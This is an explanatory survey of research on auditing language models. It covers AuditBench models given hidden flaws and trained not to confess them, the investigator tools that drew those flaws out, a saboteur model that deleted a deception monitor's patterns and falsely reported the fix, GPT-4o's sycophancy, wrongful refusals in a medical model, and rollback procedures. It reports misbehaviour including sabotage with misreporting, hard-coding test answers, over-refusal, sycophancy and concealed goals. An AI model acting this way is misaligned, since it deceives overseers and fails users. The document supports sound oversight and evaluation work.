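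Some of the flaws appear in ordinary conversation. One model flatters every user, for example, and another promotes itself. Others appear only in particular settings. One model gives only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. Another slightly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and a third invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety.

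The first method of planting a flaw is transcript distillation. A Claude model acts out the flaw in 3,000 conversations, and the developers fine-tune the target on these and 3,000 ordinary ones. The second method uses synthetic documents. The developers generate 40,000 texts about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 displayed the flaw, then train the target on these descriptions of the behaviour instead of demonstrations. In one sample outline, people share AI-written recipes that include chocolate where it does not belong, following an invented Oxford study of reward models.

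Many of the models confessed their planted flaws when questioned. In a March 2026 blog post, Sheshadri and colleagues reported that transcript models confessed on about 9% of test prompts and document models on 51%. They then trained the models not to confess. An automated attacker tried to extract confessions, sometimes by forcing a reply to begin with words such as "Secret goal description:". A second language model then rewrote each confession to remove the revealing parts.

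Suppose the model with the Russian bias admits to it under this pressure, and the second model rewrites the admission as a bland denial. Supervised fine-tuning trains the target on the denial alone. The alternative, Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), also uses the original admission as an example of what not to write. Like DPO, KTO needs no reward model, but it learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. After KTO, the confession rate was about 1% for transcript models and 2% for document models.

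### The investigator agent and its score

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from October 2025. It can always set a system prompt, send messages and continue a conversation with the target, and in most configurations it has one further tool. It keeps a log of observations and a list of suspected flaws. After writing 25,000 tokens, not counting tool output, it must narrow its findings to ten guesses. Another language model then compares the guesses with the true flaw, and the investigation succeeds if any of them correctly describes it.

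Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 investigations of each target with each of 13 tool configurations, so every configuration has 896 runs behind it.

This scoring favors the investigator, because it doesn't penalize nine wrong guesses. A real auditor would have to check all ten. The score also doesn't measure false alarms on a sound model, since every target has a planted flaw and the investigator knows there is one to find.

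Repeating an investigation raises the chance of finding a flaw. If a single run finds it with probability 1/16, ten independent runs find it at least once with probability 1 − (15/16)¹⁰, or about 48%. But those ten runs may also produce a hundred guesses, and someone has to recognize the right one.

### Which tools helped

With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three of the additional tools change how it can prompt the target. Prefilling forces the target's reply to start with chosen words. User sampling has the target write the next message as if it were the user. Text completion drops the chat format and has the target continue raw text. None of the three improved on ordinary chat until Sheshadri and colleagues added scaffolding. With scaffolding, an auxiliary model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all and gives the investigator the results.

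| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri transcripts | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The model that favours Anthropic's staff shows how scaffolded user sampling works. This target behaves normally unless a user mentions working at Anthropic, so the investigator rarely found its flaw by ordinary questioning. When asked to write user messages, the target wrote messages from people who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, much like those in its training data. The investigator then compared how the target treated users from different companies. In the versions with supervised training against confession, the investigator identified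 the flaw in 15 of 16 runs on the document model and 14 of 16 on the transcript model.

The scaffolded tools count as black-box because they read no activations, but an ordinary chat window does not let users force the start of a reply or switch off the chat format. The 35.5% figure is therefore more relevant for an outsider with only a customer account.

Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic, expands short seed instructions into conversations with a target model and has a judging model score them. Here it used 106 standard seeds, and the investigator received the 50 most worrying transcripts. The investigator did slightly worse with these transcripts than without them, but it found different flaws. It recognized excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using ordinary chat, while its successes with the animal-welfare flaw fell from 60 to 37. Many of the standard seeds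 concern opportunities for sabotage, which have little to do with either flaw.

White-box tools did poorly. Sheshadri and colleagues tried five of them:

- two kinds of steering, which add a chosen direction to the target's activations while it writes;
- sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that people can label;
- the logit lens, which reads off the tokens that a middle layer would predict;
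- activation oracles, language models trained to describe another model's activations in words.

These tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that were trained on documents and given supervised training not to confess. Among models trained with KTO, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 points for those trained on documents and 3.8 points for those trained on transcripts.

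Tools that read the model's activations did help with particular flaws. One target expresses scepticism whenever a conversation turns to specific AI legislation. On the version trained with documents and supervised fine-tuning, ordinary chat exposed this in one run out of 16. A sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and regulation, raised that to eight runs, and activation oracles raised it to 14. Scaffolded text completion reached 15 without access to the activations.

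### How much the training method mattered

Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and given supervised training against confession. The rate was 22.2% for models trained on transcripts and given KTO training against confession. In the second group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. With 224 runs per tool in each group, a gain of that size could easily be due to chance.

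The contrast is sharper for the best tool. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document models with supervised training against confession, and in 82.6% on those with KTO. The four groups are the same size, so the average for the two transcript groups must be

(4 × 58.0% − 86.6% − 82.6%) / 2 ≈ 31%.

This tool did about 50 points worse when transcripts replaced documents, and four points worse when KTO replaced supervised fine-tuning on the document models. A likely reason is that the document models learned their flaw from raw text, so when the tool has them continue raw text, some of what they write resembles the documents.

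The number of training stages cannot by itself determine how easily an auditor finds a flaw, which matters for the argument that simpler pipelines are easier to audit. All four pipelines are short, with one stage that plants the flaw and one that trains the model not to confess it. Both stages use fixed datasets and no reward model. The pipelines also share the same starting model and the same 14 flaws, yet the success rate varies by more than a factor of two.

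KTO is not a clear test of whether simpler training makes flaws easier to find. It would count as simple next to Safe RLHF, and its flaws were harder to find than those left by supervised fine-tuning. But supervised fine-tuning is simpler still, so that comparison could support the idea. The two methods of planting flaws are a better test because both use plain supervised training with the same settings but give the model different kinds of text. They also differ in quantity, 40,000 documents against 6,000 conversations, and AuditBench does not separate the effect of quantity from that of format.

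AuditBench also has no long pipeline for comparison, so a flaw that arose in Safe RLHF might be harder or easier to find than any in AuditBench. The benchmark shows that a short pipeline is not enough to make flaws easy to find, but it doesn't show whether shortening a pipeline helps.

It would help an auditor to ask the developer whether the model learned a behaviour from documents or from transcripts, because text completion is a good starting point for the first kind of model but reveals little about the second. It would also help to ask whether any stage of training penalised the model for admitting faults. AuditBench did this on purpose, but a developer could do it by accident, for instance if the people who compare answers mark down those in which the model concedes a bias.

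An error in AuditBench itself supports the narrower claim that short training pipelines make a flaw easier to trace once someone has found it. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts of investigations for behaviour they had not planted. In 2,240 of them, the target model had continued past the end of its reply and made up the user's next message, and 2,235 of those came from models trained with KTO. This pointed to the KTO data, where on average 11.2% of training pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. In the worst model, the share of flagged replies fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false positives. They had the complete training data and only one training stage to suspect, which few outside auditors would have.

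### Why useful evidence did not always help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator. They ran the tool on a fixed set of inputs, gave the output to a language model and checked whether that model could name the flaw. Some tools did well in this test but did not help the investigator, a discrepancy the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

One cause was that the investigator never used unscaffolded text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. It found the document-trained flaws in only about 15% of runs, although the scaffolded version reliably exposes them. When it used prefilling, it often forced the target to begin with words the target would probably have written anyway.

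Tools could also distract investigators. Those that read the Petri summaries sent the target about a third as many probes as those with ordinary chat, and half of these investigators used those probes to test ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. Steering towards honesty made targets report faults they did not have, and investigators followed up these false leads.

In other cases the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One target hard-codes the expected answers so that its programs pass a given set of tests. The sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. The Petri summaries described exactly this, but the investigator reported flattery.

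Anyone who evaluates an auditing tool by its output alone may therefore overrate it. The gap also depends on which investigator uses the tool. A stronger investigator might need less scaffolding, and the white-box tools' low scores may partly reflect the limits of Claude Haiku 4.5.

### Better tools and a human reviewer

Later work improved the results for white-box access. Shenoy and colleagues trained an introspection adapter, a small set of extra weights that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. They fine-tuned about 600 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have known behaviours, then trained a single adapter across all of them to report each behaviour correctly. With the adapter attached to the AuditBench models, which were not used in its training, the investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best other white-box tool. The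 other tools' figures differ from those in the current AuditBench paper, so only the differences within this comparison are informative.

The adapter often produces reports of behaviours that do not exist. On the UK institute's two sandbagging models, 33.0% of its answers described some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of its answers on AuditBench models that do not sandbag. On the replica of the Marks model, it revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours, up from two, but its answers never named the objective behind them. An auditor would also need the model's weights and would have to build a new adapter for each base model.

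A human reviewer can make up for some of an agent's failings. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a reduced version of Anthropic's audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three had learned to sabotage work at Anthropic, and two were harmless. When asked to fix a crashing program that screened AI output for signs of deception, one saboteur deleted the patterns the program searched for and reported the problem solved.

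Anthropic's internal version of Petri held about 2,100 conversations with each model. On its own, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs, in its report and in its average scores. The researcher who reviewed its output classified all five models correctly within two hours, largely by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The agent had usually flagged these correctly when it judged them individually, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of conversations.

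The training method does not explain why the agent caught one saboteur and missed two. All three models underwent supervised fine-tuning on transcripts of sabotage. The transcripts for the one it caught came from instructions to do as much damage as possible, while those for the two it missed came from instructions to avoid being noticed. One of the missed models was also trained on synthetic documents, the method that made AuditBench models easiest to audit.

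The choice of comparison also mattered. All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released Sonnet 4.5, and this general misbehaviour made the subtler saboteurs hard to detect from average scores. Treutlein and colleagues note that the scores would have revealed the saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as the released one. An auditor comparing successive versions of a model faces the same difficulty whenever the earlier version is itself erratic.

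### From planted flaws to natural ones

The AuditBench models differ from a released product in ways that could make an audit either easier or harder. The developers planted each flaw by narrow fine-tuning, which other research has found to leave readable traces in a model's activations. A flaw that emerges gradually from a large and varied training run may leave fainter traces. The system prompt also always tells the targets to play a fictional character, whereas an auditor of a real product may not know which prompt or setting brings out the flaw. On the other hand, Llama has faults of its own, and an investigator gets no credit for correctly reporting one because only the planted flaw counts.

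In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) worked with the smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had built from Qwen3-14B with the same data. Using criteria set in advance, they selected seven that showed their planted behaviour clearly compared with ordinary Qwen3-14B. Screening matters because a model that barely shows its flaw can make a good auditing tool seem ineffective. The 56 larger models all showed their flaws more strongly than untrained Llama.

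Kane and colleagues used the seven models to test a different kind of audit, based on how readily a model learns a behaviour. They reason that a model which already has a hidden tendency needs less training to show it openly. They fine-tune the model on examples of the suspected behaviour but update only a random fraction p of the trainable weights, and then compute

R = (score after training a fraction p) / (score after training all of them),

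where the score measures how strongly the model shows the behaviour. They compare the result with that of a model thought not to have the flaw. With 10–20% of the weights in training, the seven AuditBench models separated clearly from ordinary Qwen3-14B, even though the examples were only related to the planted flaws. For the model that is sceptical of AI legislation, for instance, they used answers in favour of releasing advanced AI quickly.

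In a separate experiment, Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models. In each pair, one model was harmless and the other misbehaved only if the system prompt said that nobody would review its replies. Without that trigger, ten standard attacks drew out the misbehaviour from both models at indistinguishable rates, but the researchers could tell them apart with limited fine-tuning.

The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Other researchers had discovered this through a large automated search for prompts. When 5% of the weights were trained, R was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found. Limited fine-tuning does not reveal what triggers a flaw, and an auditor has to suspect a behaviour before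 testing for it. Kane and colleagues have not established how often the method misses a real flaw or reports one that isn't there.

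## Two records of repeated updating: a healthcare assistant and GPT-4o

Researchers planted the flaws in AuditBench, but faults in a released model more often arise by accident, when an update that improves one behaviour makes another worse. Two records from 2025 show how this happens. In the first, researchers retrained small healthcare assistants over five rounds and measured every version. In the second, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release.

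### Five rounds of retraining

Huy Nghiem and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Oracle describe the first case in *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants through Iterative Preference Alignment*. They used four open-weight models with three to eight billion parameters: two Llama models from Meta, Mistral-7B, and Meditron-8B, a Llama model with extra training on medical texts. The prompts came from CARES, a public set of over 18,000 synthetic medical questions at four levels of harm. One harmless question is about how doctors decide to refer a patient to a specialist, and a moderately harmful one is about how a doctor could falsify records to justify prescribing controlled substances.

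Every round followed the same steps:

1. The model answered about 8,200 training prompts.
2. A judge, which was also a language model, labelled each answer as "accept", "caution" or "refuse". The prompt's level of harm determined whether that was the right response.
3. KTO trained the model on these answers, marked as good or bad.
4. DPO trained the result further on pairs of answers. The model had written only one answer per prompt, so the original model wrote a contrasting one on instruction, and the judge discarded it if it was not of the requested kind.
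5. The judge compared the versions before and after DPO on 1,000 validation prompts, and the better one went into the next round.

The safety score in this study gives a point for refusing a harmful prompt or answering a harmless one, and full or partial credit for caution on the milder harmful prompts. The wrongful refusal rate is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused or answered only with caution. To choose between versions, the researchers combined the two:

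overall score = 0.6 × safety score + 0.4 × (1 − wrongful refusal rate).

The paper's headline result, a 42% improvement in safety, comes from Meditron, whose safety score rose from 0.57 to 0.81 in the first round. In the same round, its wrongful refusals rose from 17% to 79%, meaning it had stopped giving straight answers to most harmless prompts. About 78% of the prompts in CARES are harmful, so a model that refused everything would score about 0.78, almost as much as Meditron did. Meditron did improve on harmful prompts, where these figures imply a rise from about half the available points to 97%.

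The next table shows the version that went forward from each round when the models judged their own answers during training. The figures are ratings by an independent judge, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, with the safety score first and the wrongful refusal rate second.

| Round | Llama-3B | Llama-8B | Meditron-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 / 19% | 0.70 / 19% | 0.78 / 81% | 0.59 / 17% |
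| 2 | 0.65 / 11% | 0.72 / 19% | 0.78 / 78% | 0.62 / 14% |
| 3 | 0.67 / 7% | 0.73 / 17% | 0.82 / 55% | 0.59 / 17% |
| 4 | 0.76 / 12% | 0.75 / 25% | 0.82 / 57% | 0.62 / 22% |
| 5 | 0.81 / 22% | 0.74 / 28% | 0.82 / 53% | 0.62 / 18% |

Only about 215 of the 1,000 validation prompts were harmless, so a wrongful refusal rate near 20% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. Chance could explain Mistral's changes, but almost certainly not Llama-3B's rise from 7% to 22%.

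The paper's summary doesn't always match its tables. It describes Meditron's refusals as escalating, but they jumped in the first round and then fell. It also says that KTO generally outperformed DPO, although the DPO version went forward in 13 of these 20 rounds. An auditor should ask for the results of each round rather than rely on a summary of the trend.

### How the choice of judge affected the result

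Nghiem and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as a stand-in for human experts. Its labels agreed well with their own on 200 answers (0.81, where 1 is perfect). For training, they tried three kinds of judge: the model being trained, an unmodified Llama-3B, and a Llama-3B fine-tuned to reproduce GPT-4o-mini's labels.

The models often misjudged their own responses. In the fifth round, Mistral's own labels put its rate of wrongful refusals at zero, while GPT-4o-mini, the independent judge, put it at 18%. Llama-8B overcounted its wrongful refusals. In the third round, it applied that label to its responses to 70% of harmless prompts, compared with 17% according to GPT-4o-mini. Only Llama-3B's labels stayed reasonably close to GPT-4o-mini's.

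Using an external judge reduced Meditron's excessive refusals but introduced new errors. The fine-tuned judge had matched GPT-4o-mini's labels on 86% of answers in a test, but by the fifth round it put Meditron's wrongful refusal rate at 9%, compared with 46% according to GPT-4o-mini. The unmodified judge was too strict and overestimated the rate, at 36% compared with GPT-4o-mini's 21%. Training with the unmodified judge gave Meditron almost the same safety score as training with the fine-tuned one (0.70 against 0.71) and less than half the wrongful refusals.

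A likely explanation is that the judge was fine-tuned on answers from the four original models, and later rounds produced much more cautious answers. If so, a judge that was accurate before an update needs to be checked again on the new version's answers.

These errors explain why Nghiem and colleagues still require human oversight of the pipeline. They consider it well suited to refinement after deployment because each round starts from an existing version, trains a small set of additional weights on a single graphics processor, and lets the developer swap the judge or the training method. But if the judge is wrong, it supplies bad labels and then approves the model trained on them, so someone outside the loop has to check both the labels and the model. The study is weak evidence about deployment because its prompts were synthetic and no patients or clinicians used the assistants.

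### When to stop, and who sets the weights

Since the gains tended to level off, the researchers suggest stopping once the gains stay below a small threshold for several rounds. They warn that results fluctuate. GPT-4o-mini's safety scores for Llama-3B, for example, were 0.67, 0.65 and 0.67 in the first three rounds, so a developer who stopped after two rounds without a gain would have missed the later rise to 0.81. The overall score, which also counts wrongful refusals, would have been a better guide because it rose until the fourth round and then slipped slightly.

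The 0.6 in that score is a policy choice, and it can determine which model goes forward. In the second round with the unmodified Llama-3B as judge, the KTO version of Meditron had a safety score of 0.69 and a wrongful refusal rate of 26%. The DPO version had a higher safety score, 0.79, but a wrongful refusal rate of 53%.

| Weight on safety | KTO version | DPO version | Goes forward |
|---|---|---|---|
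| 0.6 | 0.6 × 0.69 + 0.4 × 0.74 = 0.710 | 0.6 × 0.79 + 0.4 × 0.47 = 0.662 | KTO |
| 0.8 | 0.8 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.74 = 0.700 | 0.8 × 0.79 + 0.2 × 0.47 = 0.726 | DPO |

The preferred model changes at a weight of 0.73. Nghiem and colleagues think the weight should depend on the use, because wrongful refusals drive people away from a service that directs patients to care, while a tool that supports clinical decisions must give almost no unsafe answers. A developer who chose the weight after seeing the results could justify either model, so an auditor should check that the developer set it beforehand.

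### Safety patches

A developer can also leave the model's weights unchanged and add a small, removable correction. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, train a prefix that goes before every prompt. The prefix consists of 50 "virtual tokens", lists of numbers in the form that the model uses internally for words. For a Llama 2 model with seven billion weights and 4,096 numbers per token, the prefix adds 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 parameters, or 0.003% of the model.

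Training requires a safer reference model but uses only its written answers. The researchers first train the prefix to make the original model imitate these answers, then use DPO to make it favour them over its own. For DPO, they keep a pair of answers only if the two differ clearly in risk and the preferred one is safe enough by an absolute standard. This avoids teaching the model to prefer a harmful answer just because the alternative was worse.

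In tests on toxic language and gender bias, the patched models came close to their reference models, while an ordinary written instruction to be safe or fair helped little. Arif and colleagues report safety gains comparable to those from a common fine-tuning method that trains about 200 times as many parameters.

The patch is useful for auditing mainly because it is separate from the model's weights. An auditor can run the same weights with and without the prefix and attribute any systematic difference to it, and a developer can withdraw the change by deleting one small file. The prefix can still alter answers on subjects it was not meant to affect, so the patched model needs the full set of tests. Two patches that work well alone also need testing together, because changes can interact, as they apparently did in GPT-4o.

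### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or the user's interests. The GPT-4o update led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions, according to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's fuller account, published a week after the release.

OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each one, engineers tested many small changes to the training process separately and then combined them in a single model. They trained the model first with supervised fine-tuning and then with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers.

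The April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, and the memory feature made sycophancy worse in some cases.

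The company's offline tests, in which a model answers a fixed set of prompts, generally looked good. So did the A/B test, which gives a small group of users the new version and compares their reactions with those of users on the old one. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based partly on unnamed employees, reports that several candidate versions reached the A/B test. It reports that users preferred the answers of one called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

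The staff responsible for ChatGPT's tone disagreed and told colleagues that HH felt off. Employees also opened a chat channel to discuss its sycophancy. In OpenAI's milder account, some testers found the behaviour "slightly" off, and their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy. In both accounts, the company put the favourable user data ahead of the testers' doubts.

OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, but the company had no sycophancy test that could block a release. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that a sycophancy test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

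OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. Users noticed the problem over the weekend and posted examples (Engadget, *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo*, 2025). One user asked mockingly whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that it had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

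The rollback removed the worst behaviour, but the version it restored, known internally as GG, was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had publicly blamed "the last couple of" updates for the sycophancy, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding.

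### What OpenAI changed, and what later evidence shows

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account, it said it would change its release process to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, an optional trial phase for volunteers before some launches, and public notes on the known limitations of even small updates.

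OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports sycophancy scores on a fixed set of prompts, with lower scores better. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and GPT-5's main chat model scored 0.052. In early A/B tests on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. An A/B test in April had missed the sycophancy because it measured what people liked, but these later tests measured sycophancy directly.

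OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training GPT-5. If the same or similar graders produced the training and test scores, part of the improvement could reflect those graders' preferences, as it did with Safe RLHF's helpfulness scores. Tests by people who did not build the reward are therefore useful. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* reports two such tests. Researchers in New York and London found safety changes in GPT-5.2 compared with GPT-4o, and the non-profit Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, encouraged delusions and dependence less.

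Later reporting suggests that the April update was part of a longer problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. These cases don't establish that the chatbot caused the crises, and HH was in full use for only a few days. The company's investigators had been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but did not yet search conversations for signs of self-harm or distress. Puzzling emails that users sent to Altman in March were one early warning.

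GPT-4o also proved hard to withdraw. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that OpenAI tried to retire it in August 2025 but restored it for paying subscribers after protests, and set its final retirement for 13 February 2026. A rollback plan should therefore account for users who prefer the faulty version.

### Would smaller changes have made the fault easier to trace?

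OpenAI tested its changes one at a time before combining them. Suppose the main reward signal scores a frank answer 1.0 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.4 points. The frank answer still leads by 0.6 points with one change and by 0.2 with two, but with all three the flattering answer leads by 0.2. Each change would look harmless in separate tests that recorded only which answer won.

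Releasing the changes one at a time would have helped more. In this example, the fault would appear with the third change, so engineers would know what to withdraw first. They might wrongly blame the third change alone, although the first two had used up most of the margin and removing any one of the three would fix the fault. A test that measured the margin would have shown it shrinking from the first change.

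If the developer has already combined the changes, it can retrain the model three times, leaving out a different change each time. SafeDPO's short training time would make this quick for a small model. For GPT-4o, OpenAI said several changes each contributed to the problem, while the New York Times reported that internal teams blamed the excessive weight given to conversations users had liked. Neither account describes a retraining experiment to separate the changes' effects.

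All of this helps only after someone has noticed the fault, and a simpler pipeline would not have revealed it. If annotators had preferred flattering answers, DPO would have reinforced the flattery, and so would SafeDPO unless the annotators had also labelled it unsafe. A test for sycophancy was the most reliable remedy, but other measures might also have worked. OpenAI's testers had noticed something wrong without such a test, and a rule giving their objections more weight might have stopped the release. Automated auditors might also have reported the sycophancy, since the AuditBench investigator often detected excessive deference to users when given Petri transcripts.

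Both cases had a weakness in how developers chose the next version. Mistral's labels hid its wrongful refusals, and users in OpenAI's A/B test rewarded the sycophancy that later became the problem. Nghiem and colleagues could see the error because they had measured wrongful refusals from the start and had a second judge. OpenAI had a far larger product, more changes to combine and no equivalent measure of sycophancy. Even a known fault can be hard to remove. Researchers quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that targeted fixes might reduce sycophancy a little, but that fully addressing it would require more substantial changes to how companies develop and train models.

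### Errors that build up over rounds

In iterative RLHF, developers periodically retrain the reward model on answers from the current version of the language model. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) shows how this retraining, which should correct the reward model's mistakes, can reinforce them. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and these answers then make up much of the data for the next reward model. Standard training ignores this effect because it treats the reward model as fixed.

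Their remedy adds a correction to the reward for each answer. In its simplest form it is proportional to

−(r − U) · ‖∇r‖²,

where r is the reward model's score, U is the answer's true value, and ‖∇r‖² measures how strongly training on that answer would change its score. The correction therefore penalises overrated answers, most of all those with a large influence on the next reward model. Developers do not know U, so the researchers estimate the error from the change between two successive reward models. If an answer scored 8 before retraining and 6 afterwards, the first model had probably overrated it.

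They tried this on a Llama model with one billion weights over 500 rounds of training, using another language model in place of human annotators. A third model compared the answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The version with the practical correction won 242 comparisons against 201 for standard iterative RLHF, with 374 ties. A version with access to the substitute annotators' true preferences won 440 to 256.

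The experiment was small, and the theory covers reward models that developers retrain, so it doesn't apply directly to the KTO and DPO rounds in the healthcare study. For pipelines with a reward model, the theory suggests that an auditor could keep a fixed set of answers, score them with each successive reward model and look for kinds of answer whose scores drift.

Repeatedly fine-tuning a model on selected outputs can change it even without a reward model. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* describes a four-billion-weight model that attempted planning puzzles. A program kept only the correct solutions, and the researchers fine-tuned the next generation on them. After five generations, the model solved about three times as many tasks in two kinds of puzzle and five times as many in a third. The researchers prove that this procedure is a special case of reinforcement learning,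 with a reward of one for each solution kept and zero for the rest. The filter was reliable for these puzzles, but if users kept mainly the answers that flattered them, the same process could strengthen flattery. The experiment did not test this.

### An audit cycle for one update

In this hypothetical example, a developer wants to change a chatbot's feedback signal, memory feature and training data. All figures, including the thresholds, are invented.

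Before training starts, the developer freezes 5,000 test prompts for sycophancy, along with the grader, the system prompt and the sampling settings. Nobody may train on these prompts or use this grader as a reward. Similar sets cover harmful requests and wrongful refusals, because Meditron showed that improving on one can worsen the other. The developer also writes down that an update can be released only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a rise of more than 0.5 percentage points in the rate of any of these failures.

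Both versions then answer the same prompts, and people check a sample of the grader's labels on the new version's answers. Prompts on which both versions behave alike say nothing about the change, so the comparison depends on the others. If b prompts draw a sycophantic answer only from the new version and c only from the old one, the rise among n prompts is approximately

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 · √(b + c)/n.

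| Result on 5,000 prompts | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic in both versions | 110 | 102 |
| Only in the new version (b) | 90 | 52 |
| Only in the old version (c) | 40 | 48 |
| Rate, old version → new version | 3.0% → 4.0% | 3.0% → 3.1% |
| 95% interval for the rise, in points | 0.55 to 1.45 | −0.31 to 0.47 |
| Decision | Block | Pass |

After the first candidate fails, the developer retrains it three times, omitting one change each time. The version without the new feedback signal becomes the second candidate and passes. Testers then try it by hand. If one objects in writing, the developer delays the release until someone has answered the objection or turned it into a test.

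OpenAI reported that GPT-5's main chat model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and sexually exploitative content. It noted that another of its models performed similarly on the hate speech, judged the sexual content failures to be of low severity, and promised improvements. A developer may have good reasons to release such a model, but a fixed, written rule would also require it to state them before launch.

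In a staged release, the new version goes first to a random 1% of users, then to 10%, and finally to everyone. At each stage the developer grades one reply from each of 20,000 users on each version. Suppose 200 replies from the old version are sycophantic and 260 from the new one. The rise is 0.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.5. The developer's rule is to roll back the update whenever this interval lies entirely above zero, even if users rate the update more highly. With 20 such measures, however, even a harmless update would set off about one false alarm every two stages. The developer therefore pauses the expansion after an alarm and repeats the measurement on fresh replies before rolling back, but rolls back immediately after a severe failure.

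A rollback works only if the developer has kept the old weights, system prompt and serving software together and has practised restoring them. The developer should roll back to the latest version that passes all current tests, including any added since that version's release. If OpenAI had been able to run its later sycophancy test on GG in April 2025, it would have known how much of the sycophancy would remain after the rollback.

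After an incident, the developer expands the frozen tests with prompts that expose the fault and runs those prompts on older versions of the model. OpenAI did part of this in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, comparing the default model of 15 August 2025 with the 3 October version that replaced it on existing and newly created test sets.

Comparing each update only with the one before it can still miss a slow decline. Suppose each update may raise the sycophancy rate by less than 0.5 percentage points, and the tests are large enough to show that a rise of 0.4 points is below that limit. Ten successive updates that each raise the rate by 0.4 points will then all pass, and the rate will go from 3% to 7%. The developer should therefore also compare every candidate with one fixed older version and limit the total rise.

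## A forecast of misbehaviour checked against real use

OpenAI had no sycophancy test that could block the GPT-4o update of April 2025. In June 2026 the company announced deployment simulation, a method that takes its prompts from real conversations rather than a list written in advance. Before a release, researchers replay recent ChatGPT conversations with the new model, count each kind of misbehaviour in its replies, and forecast how common each will be in real use. After the release, they measure real use in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

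As with other behavioural tests, a simpler alignment pipeline would not make this one cheaper. What it requires is a large supply of conversations.

### The five steps

Williams and colleagues divide the method into five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
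3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has yet listed.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader's instructions for each kind, and record the share of replies that show it. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

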